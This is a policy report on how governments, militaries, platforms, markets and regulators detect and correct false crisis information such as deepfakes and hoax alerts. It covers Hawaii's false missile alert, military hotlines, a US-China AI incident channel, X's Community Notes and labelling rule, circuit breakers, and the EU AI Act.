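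Governor Ige knew at 8:09 that the alert was false but did not share the agency's denial until 8:24. He later admitted that he did not know his Twitter password, according to GBH's *Why the Delay Correcting False Alert Hawaii Governor Forgot Twitter Password* (2018). The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said that it sent the correction after FEMA had authorised it. Waiting for FEMA explains little of the delay, because FEMA confirmed the choice of message within three minutes and the agency took another 15 to send the correction. The FCC blamed the delay largely on a lack of preparation.

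In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, McGinnis (2018) said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The checklist used by Hawaii's emergency management agency also had no step for correcting a false alert. The FCC advised agencies to send corrections over the same systems that carried the error. Calls from the public overwhelmed the Hawaii agency's staff, none of whom reported using the priority phone services available to them, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The agency has since written correction templates and now requires two people to send an alert.

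A ministry facing a deepfake is in a worse position than Hawaii was after its 2018 false missile alert. It first has to learn that the fake exists, and it can't post a correction from the accounts that spread it, because it doesn't control them. It could send an alert to every phone, but that would spread the rumour further. The ministry can still apply Hawaii's simpler lessons by drafting the text in advance, deciding who may release it, and making sure that person can log in.

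### When a denial carries weight

The most useful denial usually comes from whoever is closest to the scene, such as the county fire department in the Pentagon case. The denial also needs a channel that nobody else controls. During the fighting of May 2025, the port of Karachi's own X account announced damage that had not happened. Organisations should therefore have a second channel ready in case they lose control of the first.

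A denial is informative only if the government would probably not have issued it had the report been true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report is as likely to be true as false, and that the government denies 95% of false reports. If it would deny only 5% of true ones, its denial cuts the probability that the report is true from 50% to 5%. If it would deny 80% of true ones, the probability falls only to 46%. So even an accurate denial can have almost no effect if the government is distrusted.

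Governments have given people reasons to distrust official statements. In January 2020, Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran before admitting it. On the day the plane came down, President Donald Trump said that an Iranian missile attack on a base in Iraq had harmed no Americans. The Pentagon later reported brain injuries in more than 100 troops.

Vague or contradictory statements also weaken corrections. ISD attributes the poor record of corrections on X in May 2025 partly to Indian and Pakistani spokespeople, who gave limited and sometimes conflicting information. A government with an obvious interest in denying an attack can make its denial more credible by offering something outsiders can check, such as access for reporters or dated footage of the undamaged site. In wartime, it may refuse for the same reason it hides real damage.

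### Lines between rival militaries

On a private call, a general can tell a counterpart things that his government would not say publicly. He also has a reason to be truthful, since a lie would make the next call less useful.

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. Their staffs speak every week, and the directors speak when they need to. On 10 May 2025, the Pakistani director called at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and the two agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held.

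A hotline helps only if governments use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing no one, and acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan asked why India had not told it immediately.

The United States and Russia exchange written messages through nuclear risk reduction centres set up under a 1987 agreement. Staff in Washington and Moscow work around the clock and send encrypted notices in fixed formats. Under a separate 1988 agreement, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. This notice makes it harder to mistake a test for an attack, even if a fabricated video of the launch appears online. The leaders' hotline, which dates from 1963, also uses text.

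Voice cloning is little threat to a text channel, and the channel's encryption helps confirm which centre sent a message. The Indian–Pakistani line carries speech, but it connects known offices whose staff talk regularly, so an impostor would need access to the line as well as a convincing voice. The two armies do not publish how they confirm a caller's identity.

Ordinary telephones offer much weaker protection against impersonation. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man pretending to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, got through to Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, eventually reached Mukherjee, who denied making the call. The hoaxer did not use AI, but in 2025 someone used it to imitate the voice of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign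 ministers through the messaging app Signal.

An official who receives an alarming call can hang up and ring back on a number already on file, or ask for written confirmation over a secure line. Either check takes only a few minutes and confirms who is speaking, but not whether they are telling the truth. In 2022, for example, Russia's defence minister made the false "dirty bomb" allegations in genuine calls to his NATO counterparts.

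### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's version uses "AI incidents" but is otherwise almost identical, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The quoted statements do not define an incident or specify who would answer the line.

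Wang Zhiyuan (2026) wrote on the Chinese site Huxiu that the channel was still only a concept in late September. China and the United States had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

Wang infers from the dates that the channel is connected with an incident that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. Neither government has confirmed that the incident is connected with the channel.

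That false signal came from a chatbot's text rather than a fabricated image, but it reached the people planning an operation, as a deepfake might. Calling Beijing would have been a poor way to check it, because China would probably have denied the shipment whether or not it existed. The senior analyst could instead check the report against the underlying evidence.

It is unclear whether the channel would cover deepfakes. A fabricated video of a Chinese missile strike might count as an AI incident, while video-game footage with the same caption might not, and officials would not know at first which it was. A military line avoids that problem because the caller can ask whether the strike happened. The two defence ministers had already agreed on new military channels in November 2025, according to Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025). At the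 September summit the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

New hotlines will not guarantee that the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

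Rivals could also warn each other about suspected fakes. Before the summit, American and Chinese officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A useful notice could be as short as a missile-test notification. It could include a copy of the file, where it first appeared, and a statement that the sender's forces are not doing what it shows. The recipient could check that statement against its own sensor data.

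A state could abuse such notices by labelling genuine footage of its own attack as fake, an example of the liar's dividend. It might also stay silent about a real fake if explaining its evidence would reveal how it monitors the other side. Participants at the 2018 workshop on nuclear warning proposed a shared body for sensor data. This would reduce the need to trust the sender, but both rivals would have to trust the body.

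### X's rule on paid war footage

On 3 March 2026 X announced that it would suspend users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted videos of armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them. A second violation would bring a permanent suspension from the programme. X said it would find violations through Community Notes (corrections written by users) and through metadata or other signals from AI tools.

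X's labelling rule applies only to users in its revenue programme and only to AI-generated conflict videos, as Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) explains. It would not have covered the false picture of the Pentagon, which was a still image, or most of the false footage of Karachi, which was miscaptioned rather than AI-generated. Users may also keep sharing the videos, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026). The rule could therefore discourage people from posting new fakes, but it does not slow the spread of those already posted.

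Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, looked at notes from the first days of the Iran war to see what the rule might catch. They found 11 posts with a published note about unlabelled or misleading AI media, and at least 38 whose proposed notes had too few ratings to appear:

| Posts | Number | Combined views |
|---|---|---|
| With a published note | 11 | over 36 million |
| With only unpublished notes | 38 | 47 million |

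If X relied on published notes alone, it would have caught 22% of these posts, which had about 43% of the views. Some of the unpublished notes may have been wrong, and X might have caught a few more from metadata. The sample also includes still images, which the rule does not cover. All 11 posts with published notes came from accounts with a blue check mark.

Evidence about the rule's effect is thin and mostly discouraging. About a week after the announcement, Joe Bodnar of ISD said the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*). He pointed to an AI clip of a supposed "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, which had drawn more views than X's announcement of the rule. X did not reply when Chopra, Dubey and Pestre asked how many accounts had lost their payments. X could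 test the rule by comparing paid and unpaid users' posts before and after 3 March, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that in November X showed examples of automated labels that would explain why it had flagged a post as AI-generated. These labels could appear much sooner than user-written notes, but they could also wrongly mark genuine footage of an attack as AI-generated, which would be worse than no label.

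### The record of user-written notes

X shows a note only if enough users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This protects against one political camp using notes to attack another, but it takes time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of health posts, found a median of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and a further 7.2 hours before a note received a verdict, or nearly 18 hours in all. About 88% of notes never received a verdict.

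Notes on war footage can be faster, but they are erratic. ISD's examples from the fighting between India and Pakistan show the range:

| Post | Time until a note appeared |
|---|---|
| Old photograph of a crashed Indian jet | Within 10 minutes |
| Philadelphia plane crash presented as Karachi | Within 40 minutes |
| Video-game clip posted by Pakistan's government | More than 20 hours |
| Deepfake of the Pakistani military spokesman | Never, on the two most viewed posts |

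The fastest note had disappeared by 27 May, without explanation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of published notes later disappeared. This was more likely for notes on political posts and less likely for notes on posts with pictures or video.

Notes do reduce sharing once they appear. According to research that *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews, they cut reposts by nearly half. But only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life, roughly the point at which it has received half the attention it will ever get. A note that arrives exactly then and halves the remaining spread prevents only a quarter of the total:

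50% still to come × 50% reduction = 25%.

Most notes arrive later and prevent less. They also do not seem to change the habits of the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts that received a public note with a similar number whose notes never appeared, and found no detectable drop in later misleading posts by the corrected users.

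Ordinary replies arrive much sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99% of posts that later received a note had already drawn at least one fact-checking reply. A single such reply means little, since 79% of posts with neither a note nor a request for one also drew a fact-checking reply within two hours. The number of replies is more informative. By the time a first note was typically written, posts that went on to display a note had an average of 70 fact-checking replies, compared with about nine for posts without notes. If a war video suddenly drew many such replies, a platform could send it to human reviewers or stop recommending it until someone had reviewed it.

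Brookings counted more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI in the first weeks of the Iran war, while the share of all notes that users rated helpful had been declining. A company can move paid staff to a crisis but cannot order volunteers to respond. ISD therefore recommends extra staff who know the region and its languages, and a way to escalate viral claims before news outlets repeat them.

### Why market safeguards stay idle

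American stock exchanges have three main safeguards against sudden price moves, and all of them respond to falls much larger than the hoaxes of 2013 and 2023 caused.

| Safeguard | Usual trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close | A 15-minute pause, or closure for the day if the fall reaches 20% |
| Pause in one share | A large company's price moves 5% from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds | A five-minute pause |
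| Cancelled trade | The price was clearly wrong, typically by 3% or more | The exchange may undo the trade |

The fake Pentagon picture moved the S&P 500 by about 0.3%, less than a twentieth of the fall needed for a market-wide halt. The hacked Associated Press tweet moved it by 0.93%, about an eighth of the fall needed. An exchange would not normally cancel trades made during either episode, because they took place at real market prices, even if the sellers acted on false information.

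Lower thresholds would stop the market on many ordinary days. They could also let hoaxers halt trading with a fake that now causes only a brief dip. Investors who buy at the low price help the market recover, but they would have to wait until trading resumed.

Safeguards are more useful when a hoax concerns one company. In January 2013 a Scottish trader, James Craig, impersonated research firms on Twitter and posted false claims about two American companies. One company's shares fell 28% before Nasdaq halted trading, and the other's fell 16%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged him in November 2015.

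The law can punish someone like Craig, but investigators must first find the culprit, and by then it is far too late to stop a market dip. American manipulation law generally requires proof that the person meant to deceive or was reckless. The European Union's rules also cover people who should have known that the information they spread was false, which makes it easier to act against those who carelessly amplify a fake. According to The Regulatory Review, Tom Lin argues that laws built around "discernable bad intentions" fit poorly when software makes the trades. He would punish financial firms more severely for AI-related misconduct, but more leniently if they had tried to prevent it. He also suggests that regulators feed false data into stress tests to see how firms respond. Such a test could show how trading programs react to a fabricated picture of an attack without putting anyone's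 savings at risk.

### Labelling laws and their gaps

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark their output in a way that software can detect, and it requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though a later amendment gave generators already on the market a few extra months to add the mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the higher limit applies to large firms.

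The Act's definition of a deepfake includes false images of places and events, so it fits a fabricated explosion better than most academic definitions do. The marking duty also applies to open-weight generators, but their users can still remove the mark. The disclosure duty falls on the person who uses AI to make the deepfake, unless the use is personal and non-professional. An account that only reposts someone else's fake therefore has no duty to label it under this provision.

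The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a contractor uses them. If a state made the video of the Evin prison gate as part of a military operation, the Act would not have required the state to label it, even though the clip reached European newsrooms.

The law in principle covers foreign makers if people in the EU use their system's output. In practice, a European regulator can fine a company with customers and offices in Europe, but it has little power over an anonymous account in Tehran or a man in Pakistan with 31 hacked accounts. The law is therefore most likely to work through the large commercial generators.

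China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI content since September 2025, and its platforms must look for unlabelled material. Silverman and Mantzarlis note that Vietnam's labelling law took effect on 1 March 2026. In February 2026, India tightened its rules to require platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Although this is fast by legal standards, it would have been too slow for the Pentagon hoax, which moved the market and faded within ten minutes. Governments could also use such powers to remove genuine footage that embarrasses them.

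Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can also require very large platforms to take emergency measures when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health. A board of national regulators must first recommend it. This power could help in a long war, but the procedure is too slow to counter a false report that spreads within hours.
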